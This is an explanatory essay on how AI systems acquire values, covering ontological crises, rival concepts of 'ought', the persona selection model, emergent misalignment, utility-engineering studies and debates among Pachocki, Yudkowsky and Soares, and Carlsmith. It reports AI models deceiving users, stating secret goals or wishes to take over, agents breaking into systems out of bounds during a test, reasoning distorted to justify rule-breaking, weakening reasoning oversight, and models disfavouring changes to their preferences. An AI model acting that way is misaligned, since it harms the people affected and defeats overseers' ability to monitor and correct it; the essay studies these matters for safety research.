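Concepts are the strongest link between thought and values. A dog cannot want its owner to win an election, because it has no concept of an election. If a machine had concepts that people lack, it might want things that no person has ever wanted, and if it lacked some of ours, it could not share the values that depend on them. Differences in concepts therefore matter much more to values than differences in procedure, such as Haiku's way of adding.

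A mind's concepts and its values are only loosely linked. Shared concepts don't guarantee shared values, since an arsonist and a firefighter can understand fire equally well. A creature can also care about something without having our concept of it, as a mother cat does when she guards her kittens with no idea of kinship or genes. A machine might similarly protect people even if it classified them in an unfamiliar way, at least if its classification picked out the same individuals as ours.

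The greater difficulty comes when an agent's concepts change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose makers define its goal in terms of its ontology, meaning its picture of the world. If the agent later adopts a better picture, the things its goal refers to may not appear in it, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

In his example, an agent has learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature as the motion of atoms, which it pictures as tiny objects, each in a definite place. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and perhaps do not appear at all. The agent now understands the world better, but its goal no longer determines which states of the world it should prefer.

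People have similar crises. A medieval doctor who wanted to balance her patients' four humours, and then learned that there are no humours, could still want them to be healthy, because balance had only been a means to health. A priest who has devoted his life to Apollo for Apollo's own sake has no replacement so obvious when he stops believing in the god. He might turn to music, or to his congregation, or give up altogether, and his old values don't determine which.

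One solution is to define the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. For example, the agent could aim for a reading of 20 degrees on its thermometer. But then it could achieve its goal by putting the thermometer in warm water. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent's makers care about the temperature of the room.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. For each state in the new picture, the agent works out the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one, and then calculates

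new utility = sum of (probability of each old state × utility of that old state).

The method chooses these probabilities so that each picture can reproduce the other's predictions as accurately as possible. De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the middle place about equally between the two old middle places. So the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

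Another goal would have given a less obvious result. Suppose that the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places. In the old corridor this was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new one these are different places, and de Blanc's probabilities give them utilities of

third from the left: 0.496 × 1 ≈ 0.5
second from the right: 1 × 1 = 1.

The agent would therefore go to the place second from the right. Nothing in its original goal favoured this choice, which comes from the method of translation. Another method might have sent the agent to the middle.

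De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is far too slow for large models of the world. But the problem he identified qualifies Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their final goals. An agent that wants to preserve its goal when its concepts change has to decide what counts as preserving it. Bostrom noticed this too, and cited de Blanc in a footnote. The problem also means that intelligence and goals may not stay independent over time, even if every combination of them is possible at a given moment. An agent that learns more will probably have to reinterpret its goals more often. Two machines that began with the same goal could end up with different ones because they translated it differently, and a machine that began with a human goal could lose it without rejecting it.

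### Rival concepts of "ought"

An agent in an ontological crisis might ask what it ought to want now. The Swedish philosopher Matti Eklund has raised the possibility that other thinkers have a different concept of "ought", in which case even this question would have more than one meaning.

Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, imagines a community whose language is much like English. Its members use the word "ought" as we do, to settle what to do, give advice and criticise one another, but their word applies to different actions. Eklund writes their concept as ought*. They may be entirely right about what they ought* to do, and conscientiously do it, yet often do what they ought not to do.

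Suppose that beings with a different kind of mind use the concept ought* where we use ought. What we ought to do depends partly on strict prohibitions, while what they ought* to do depends only on the total good that results. They are about to sacrifice an innocent child for the greater good. We protest that they ought not to do it. They agree, but say that they ought* to do it. When we insist that what matters is what one really ought to do, they reply that what matters* is what one really ought* to do. They then kill the child, although nobody has said anything false.

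This is worse than an ordinary moral disagreement, because there seems to be no neutral way to state it. If we ask which concept people ought to use, we are already using ours, so the answer trivially favours it, and the same happens in reverse if they ask which concept people ought* to use. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, borrows the phrase "alarming symmetry" for this situation. He thinks it is a problem for anyone who believes that reality itself favours some actions over others. A more modest realist can accept that there are equally objective truths about what one ought to do and what one ought* to do, and claim nothing more. Eklund suspects this may be his own view.

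Some philosophers deny that such a community is possible, because they think any word that guides action in the way that "ought" does must refer to what "ought" refers to. We should then translate the community's word as "ought" and conclude that its members disagree with us about sacrificing children. Davidson would probably have treated them this way too. Eklund doubts that a word's role can determine what it refers to, and several well-known theories of moral language imply that it doesn't. According to one of them, moral words refer to whatever has regulated people's use of them, which could differ between two communities that use their words for the same purpose. Eklund adds that even if no exact rival to "ought" is possible, other thinkers might organise their whole system of such concepts differently, and we would still face the question of which system to use.

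Others have looked for an answer in expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Eklund argues that it offers no answer that other theories lack. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose view was close to expressivism, tried to derive from the nature of moral judgements a form of consequentialism, on which the right action is the one with the best results. Even if he succeeded, one could still ask why anyone should make moral judgements instead of moral* ones.

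Eklund writes about communities of speakers, but his argument also applies to the hope that reason would make a superintelligence moral. The realist version of that hope assumes that a machine which knew the moral truths would be moved by them. A machine with the concept of ought* could know everything we ought to do without being moved by it, as a historian may know every rule of a code of honour without living by it. The machine would still sincerely judge that it ought* to do certain things, and would do them, so it would not be an amoralist.

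Whether a real machine could have such a concept depends partly on how it learned its words. A language model learns the word "ought" from people who use it to mean ought. If what a word refers to depends on what regulates its use, the model's word probably refers to the same thing as ours, at least at first. A machine that developed its own ways of guiding and criticising action, without learning from human speech, would be more likely to have ought*.

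## What values AI systems acquire from human text and training

A language model learns the word "ought" from human writing, so it might learn human values from the same source. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested something similar before present-day language models existed. In *You Are What You Eat* (2015), he responded to people who expected learning machines to become alien intelligences. He accepted that engineers might be unable to tell what such a machine had learned, but he denied that this would make it alien. To gain general knowledge, a machine would have to learn from the largest available store of facts about the world, the words and pictures people leave online. The categories that best account for this material are mostly those of the people who produced it. Clark called this the "big data food chain", and he suspected that the more machines learned, the more human their thinking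 would become.

The odd-one-out experiments with everyday objects support Clark's prediction about concepts. He was more tentative about values, suggesting that machines might even learn to apply ethical and emotional labels roughly as we do. But someone can apply a label without sharing the value behind it. A customs officer can learn which paintings collectors find beautiful without liking any of them. Clark acknowledged that motivation and emotion may depend on having a body, but replied that gut feelings and fear have also left traces in the human record. A machine could learn from those traces how frightened people behave without necessarily being afraid itself.

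Human writing also expresses conflicting values. A network that predicts text well has to be able to continue both a saint's letters and a swindler's, so human writing alone doesn't determine whose values the finished system will act on. Heylighen's account of absorbed values doesn't explain what determines this either.

### One character among many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) try to fill this gap in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic and credit the idea to several earlier writers. To predict the next line of a story or a forum quarrel, a network has to keep track of what the people in it know and want. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pretrained completed the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. Pretraining therefore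 produces a network that can enact many personas, meaning characters with traits and apparent aims.

Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and the network predicts this persona's replies to users. On this account, an observer can explain the system's behaviour by the Assistant's beliefs, aims and temperament, just as a reader can explain the behaviour of a character in a story by his ambition. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to ascribe beliefs and aims to the network itself, as it would be to ascribe the character's ambition to the paper the story is printed on.

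The model predicts what a system will learn from a training example. One asks what sort of character would give this answer to this question, and expects training to make the Assistant more like that character. This resembles the way a reader revises an opinion of someone in a novel. Suppose the network starts with a 99 per cent probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and 1 per cent that he is a saboteur. A careful programmer would write a certain dangerous line of code once in a thousand times, and a saboteur every second time. After one such line, the odds are

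(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 5 to 1

that he is a saboteur. Real training moves in much smaller steps, and Marks and colleagues think the comparison with evidence holds only roughly.

Several odd results fit this account. A language model trained to use archaic names for birds later stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of a sentence saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

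In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about keeping its secret goal hidden, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in its post-training rewarded this. The likelier source is the large body of human writing about dangerous AI, where making paperclips is the standard example of an alien goal.

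### An agent behind the character

Marks and colleagues contrast their model with the view that the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because this serves them. People who hold this view compare the network to a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. Its aims might be inscrutable, and it might stop playing the Assistant and pursue them in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. The opposite extreme is the "operating system" view that the network has no aims and merely runs the characters.

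There are also positions in between. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the network learns to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. None of the personas wants to keep users talking, but the system as a whole does it very well. Deception could arise in the same way. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might answer as Alice on every other subject and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. In the second case, the network misleads the user even though Bob is honest when he says he knows nothing about the 2024 Olympics.

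If the Assistant character fully explains the system's behaviour, dangerous behaviour should come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and the network's internal states when it lies should resemble those when it reads about a liar. If there is an agent behind the character, people could know the Assistant thoroughly and still be surprised by the system. But as long as that agent plays the Assistant convincingly, both hypotheses predict the same conversations, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network or from text in which the Assistant isn't speaking.

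Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format. The model wrote the rest of a data file in which such a sentence might appear, as a network with only pretraining would. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that a hidden agent is always at work, since outside conversations the model typically shows no more sign of coherent goals than a pretrained network does.

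An experiment with a coin is harder to explain. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. Heads meant a probability problem, a kind of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had tended to prefer. Tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The researchers combined five preferred tasks with five dispreferred ones and reversed the sides of the coin, which made

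5 × 5 × 2 = 50

versions, and the effect held across many of them. The network with pretraining alone typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

Here the Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, which rules out the view that post-training leaves a network that only predicts text. Marks and colleagues say that the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may have carried over to the other voices the network produces. Either way, the preference was a familiar one, whereas a hidden agent with alien aims would have no obvious reason to mind the poisoning.

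Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect characters learned in pretraining to explain most of a trained system's behaviour. After pretraining, a network can already enact people who pursue goals in many circumstances. Adapting one of these characters is a simpler way to produce the behaviour that post-training rewards than learning to pursue goals from scratch, just as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But networks trained only by reward, such as those that learned chess and Go from self-play, have acquired goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, so this argument may weaken as companies do more training by reward. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account predicting less well during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but this was an informal impression of systems that their own company makes.

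### What insecure code teaches

The best-known experimental evidence is emergent misalignment, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. As Marks and colleagues describe it, training a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also led it to express desires to harm people or take over the world. The code contains nothing about taking over the world, but according to the persona selection model, the two behaviors are connected because the same sort of person would do both. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is less likely to be a competent, ethical assistant and more likely to be malicious.

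A variation of the experiment supports this explanation. If the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The code is the same in both versions, so it can't alone explain the change in the model's conduct. The request changes what the code suggests about the character who wrote it.

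Researchers have also examined the internals of GPT-4o after training of this kind. They found a feature, which they called "toxic persona", that became more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening it produced more misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it produced less. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. The model therefore appears to have learned this persona during pretraining, and the later training appears to have made it more active.

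*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) complicates this account. It found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models do contain such a persona before post-training. Transplanting the persona from one model to another was enough to cause misalignment, although removing it gave only partial evidence that misalignment depends on it. But the training data alone did not determine whether a model adopted the persona. One common training method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. With a small enough addition, training on code with hidden flaws brought out the persona. When the researchers instead adjusted all the weights on the same data, the model moved away from the persona.

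The paper's explanation is that training lowers error in whatever way is easiest. When training can change the network only a little, turning the Assistant into a bad character is easier than building a separate mechanism for bad code. When it can change the whole network, building the separate mechanism is easier, and the character stays as it was. This explanation is plausible, and it means that predicting the result sometimes requires knowing how the developers trained the network, as well as what sort of person would write the code.

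*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work had implied. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on a difference in response length. When the researchers equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, they could make models misaligned, realign them, and make them misaligned again.

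A single figure for misalignment can also hide differences in how models misbehave. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models with publicly available weights on thirteen sets of training data. Some models were much more susceptible to misalignment than others, with no clear relation to their size. Deception increased most consistently, and every model's answers became less coherent. But models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave quite differently. For example, a model that tells ten lies in a hundred answers and one that makes ten threats would both be rated 10 per cent misaligned.

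The loss of coherence suggests another explanation, that narrow training may damage the network's ability to keep its characters apart more than it selects a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as the original network does when playing various other personas. If the Assistant still turned harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, that would show that training can select a villain without this damage.

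The pattern of misalignment also depends on what the network was like beforehand. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training and used them to predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. We would expect this if the training works on characters or associations that already exist, though it doesn't show that they are characters rather than associations.

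The obvious remedy, in Clark's metaphor, is to improve the diet. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, because so many fictional machines resemble the Terminator. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this idea on four models trained on different material about AI. Before any harmful training, the model trained on more text about well-behaved AI misbehaved substantially less. After training on each of three harmful data sets, however, all four became misaligned, and no diet was consistently better than the others. Text about well-behaved AI seems to improve a model's initial character, but it doesn't stop later training from changing it.

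These experiments only partly support Clark. The values that appear after training on insecure code are human, or at least come from human stories about villains. But a decent programmer who spent a month writing flawed code for money would not normally start wanting to rule the world. Someone reading about him, however, might well conclude that he had been a villain all along. If the persona selection model is right, the Assistant has human traits, but they change the way a reader's opinion of a character changes, rather than the way a person changes.

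### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Emergent misalignment concerns models trained to behave badly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what ordinary models value. They described 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. Each model had to pick the outcome it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would cancel out.

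They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because the answers to a repeated question vary. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the expression in brackets is 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

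Such averages exist only if the preferences are fairly consistent and don't run in a circle, as those of McCulloch's rats did. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models were also more likely to act on the same preferences when they could answer freely. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, they usually named one they had ranked highest. Across such questions, the largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time.

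The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping pretraining data, which is what Clark's food chain would predict. But some of the shared values are not ones that most people would accept. To compare the value of lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people,

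U(N) = a ln N + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. By this measure, GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

The logarithm makes such ratios look dramatic. If two countries have the same a, and b is higher by d for one of them, one life there is worth e^(d/a) lives in the other. A ratio of ten needs a gap of only 2.3a, the same as the utility gained on this curve by saving ten people instead of one, or a hundred instead of ten. The curve fitted the model's answers well, but someone who really valued lives this way would gain as much from an increase from ten survivors to a hundred as from a hundred to a thousand.

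Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from the way the questions were asked. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of the same 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model produced a hierarchy much like the one Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

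Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly, even though its choices reveal a preference. Similarly, a manager who says he has no preference between male and female applicants may still hire only men. But the model's preference might only break ties between options it otherwise ranks equally. In that case it would disappear as soon as one side had more lives to save, and the ratio of ten suggests that it did not. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the preference is only a tie-breaker. A better test would offer the neutral option when there are two lives on one side and one on the other.

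Khan and colleagues also give a more general reason for caution. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries was 0.114. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than that. The researchers also had the models judge cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences depended on whether they had to give reasons first, and sometimes on whether they answered as a hiring manager or a career coach.

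Another result from Khan and colleagues raises a problem for the persona selection model. When they asked models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An automatic search found a prompt that reduced this to 1.94 times. So a network that can convincingly play a character such as David may still be poor at playing an average Nigerian. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

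People's answers to surveys also shift with the wording, and Khan and colleagues took several of their variations from research on human respondents. But researchers can check people's stated preferences against what they buy, whom they marry and how they vote. The coin experiment is one such check for a model. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed a preference without being asked for one, and the preference matched its choices elsewhere. However, that preference concerned poisoning a city, which developers train models very firmly to refuse. Both sets of results most plausibly show that models have firm preferences about what training has strongly reinforced, and weak ones, sensitive to wording, about most other things.

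Developers can also overwrite these preferences fairly easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Larger models, however, gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles Bostrom's prediction that agents will try to keep their goals, but the models only ranked descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result does not show that any model resisted change.

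### Pachocki on why both ways of training values are fragile

Developers make AI systems by repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, "we cannot assume ...". Even if a machine has learned such principles, he argues, we cannot assume it will extend them to new cases as a person would.

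Pachocki claims only that nobody is entitled to assume that machine values are similar to human ones, not that they are alien. Different processes can produce similar results, and Clark would add that the material in this case is human even if the process isn't. But the insecure-code experiments support Pachocki, because they show models extending what they learned in a way that no human programmer would. Pierucci and colleagues think Pachocki uses "alien" mainly to describe the systems' origin and uneven abilities. That is a fair reading of much of his essay, but his worry about values is about how they generalise.

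Pachocki distinguishes between two things developers want, goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment means the system tries to accomplish the goal someone has set it, while value alignment means it holds to general principles even when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. An assistant with only goal alignment might book a traveller the cheapest flight by using a stranger's discount card, whereas one with value alignment would recognise that this was wrong even if nobody had mentioned discount cards. Pachocki regards value alignment as more important in the long term, and describes two ways developers currently try to achieve it.

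One method is to reward good behaviour. While the system learns to achieve goals, an evaluator, usually another AI system, checks its actions against a written set of principles and rewards it accordingly. According to Pachocki, this works very well in the average case but depends on which situations the training covers. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of bounds and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an effort to understand how the test was scored. If so, the agents were pursuing an assigned goal much too far, and the attack can be explained without an alien drive.

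The other way is to use what the network learned in pretraining, either by adding well-chosen text or by steering it toward the well-behaved part of what it has read. Pachocki gives the persona selection model as an example. He thinks the weakness of this approach shows up when developers go on to train the system on very hard objectives, because a model whose thoughts seem well behaved can then learn to distort them until they allow whatever achieves the goal. He believes this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, which he does not name. Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was working in a simulation would fit this description, since concluding that a system isn't real would help an agent justify following orders to break into it.

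People also fail in this second way when they badly want a result and find reasons why the rules do not apply to them. To that extent, Pachocki's example supports Clark, who predicted that if machines ever turned on us, they would do so in "all-too-familiar" ways. Clark thought we could probably avoid this by giving machines due respect and freedom, but that would do little to stop an agent from reasoning its way around a rule.

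Marks and colleagues and Pachocki also differ about how easily people could detect such a change. Marks and colleagues expect a deceptive Assistant to have internal states like those the network has when it reads about human deception, so inspectors would know what to look for. Pachocki has relied mainly on reading the reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He reports that this safeguard is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. He still calls GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but this is a company's judgement of its own product, and he admits that nobody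 has a satisfactory theory of how such systems generalise.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, and Carlsmith's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Pachocki. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they base their prediction of alien preferences mainly on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured only passing on genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and put artificial sweetener in their coffee. It gave people drives that used to go with reproduction, but technology later let them satisfy those drives in ways that didn't help them reproduce. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training, which also selects for outward results, will likewise produce drives that merely happened to go with good scores. They do not think that human text prevents this. An actor can learn to imitate every drunk in a bar without getting drunk, and a network might likewise learn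 to predict kind people without becoming kind.

The comparison with the actor is a good reason not to infer a model's values from its conversation alone. It is a weaker reason to expect alien drives, because an actor has a life and wishes of his own before he takes a part, whereas a network has neither before training. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that training creates the actor as well as the roles, and the cat-poem experiment found no sign of an actor. Post-training also differs from evolution because it starts with a network that can already enact people with recognisable aims, while evolution had no ready-made agents to select from. The comparison becomes stronger as developers use more reward-based training on tasks where enacting a human character would not help, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor readings.

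Emergent misalignment only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view. It confirms that developers can train for one thing and get another. But if training tended to produce alien drives, one might expect the misaligned models to want something bizarre, and instead they talk like film villains. A defender of their view could reply that the models are just playing another role. That is possible, but then what the models say is no longer evidence for either side.

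In his 2025 essay "How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system whose motives are alien in some respects would not necessarily cause disaster. In his view, safety depends on whether the system reliably rejects dangerous actions, including in situations it never met in training. A guide dog's motives are very different from its owner's, but it will refuse to lead her into traffic. An AI system can likewise be safe even if people could not trust it with unlimited power. On this view, human-like motives are useful mainly because they make a system's behaviour in new situations easier to predict.

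Carlsmith is right that safety and human likeness are separate requirements, and his is the easier one to meet. It still depends on the kind of generalisation that Pachocki says nobody can guarantee. Suppose an AI system rejects a dangerous option 99.99 per cent of the time, and has 100,000 independent opportunities to take one. The chance that it rejects them all is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. Most lapses would be minor, and other people or systems could catch many of them, so a single lapse need not be a disaster. Human beings would not pass this test either, which is why banks require two signatures on large payments.
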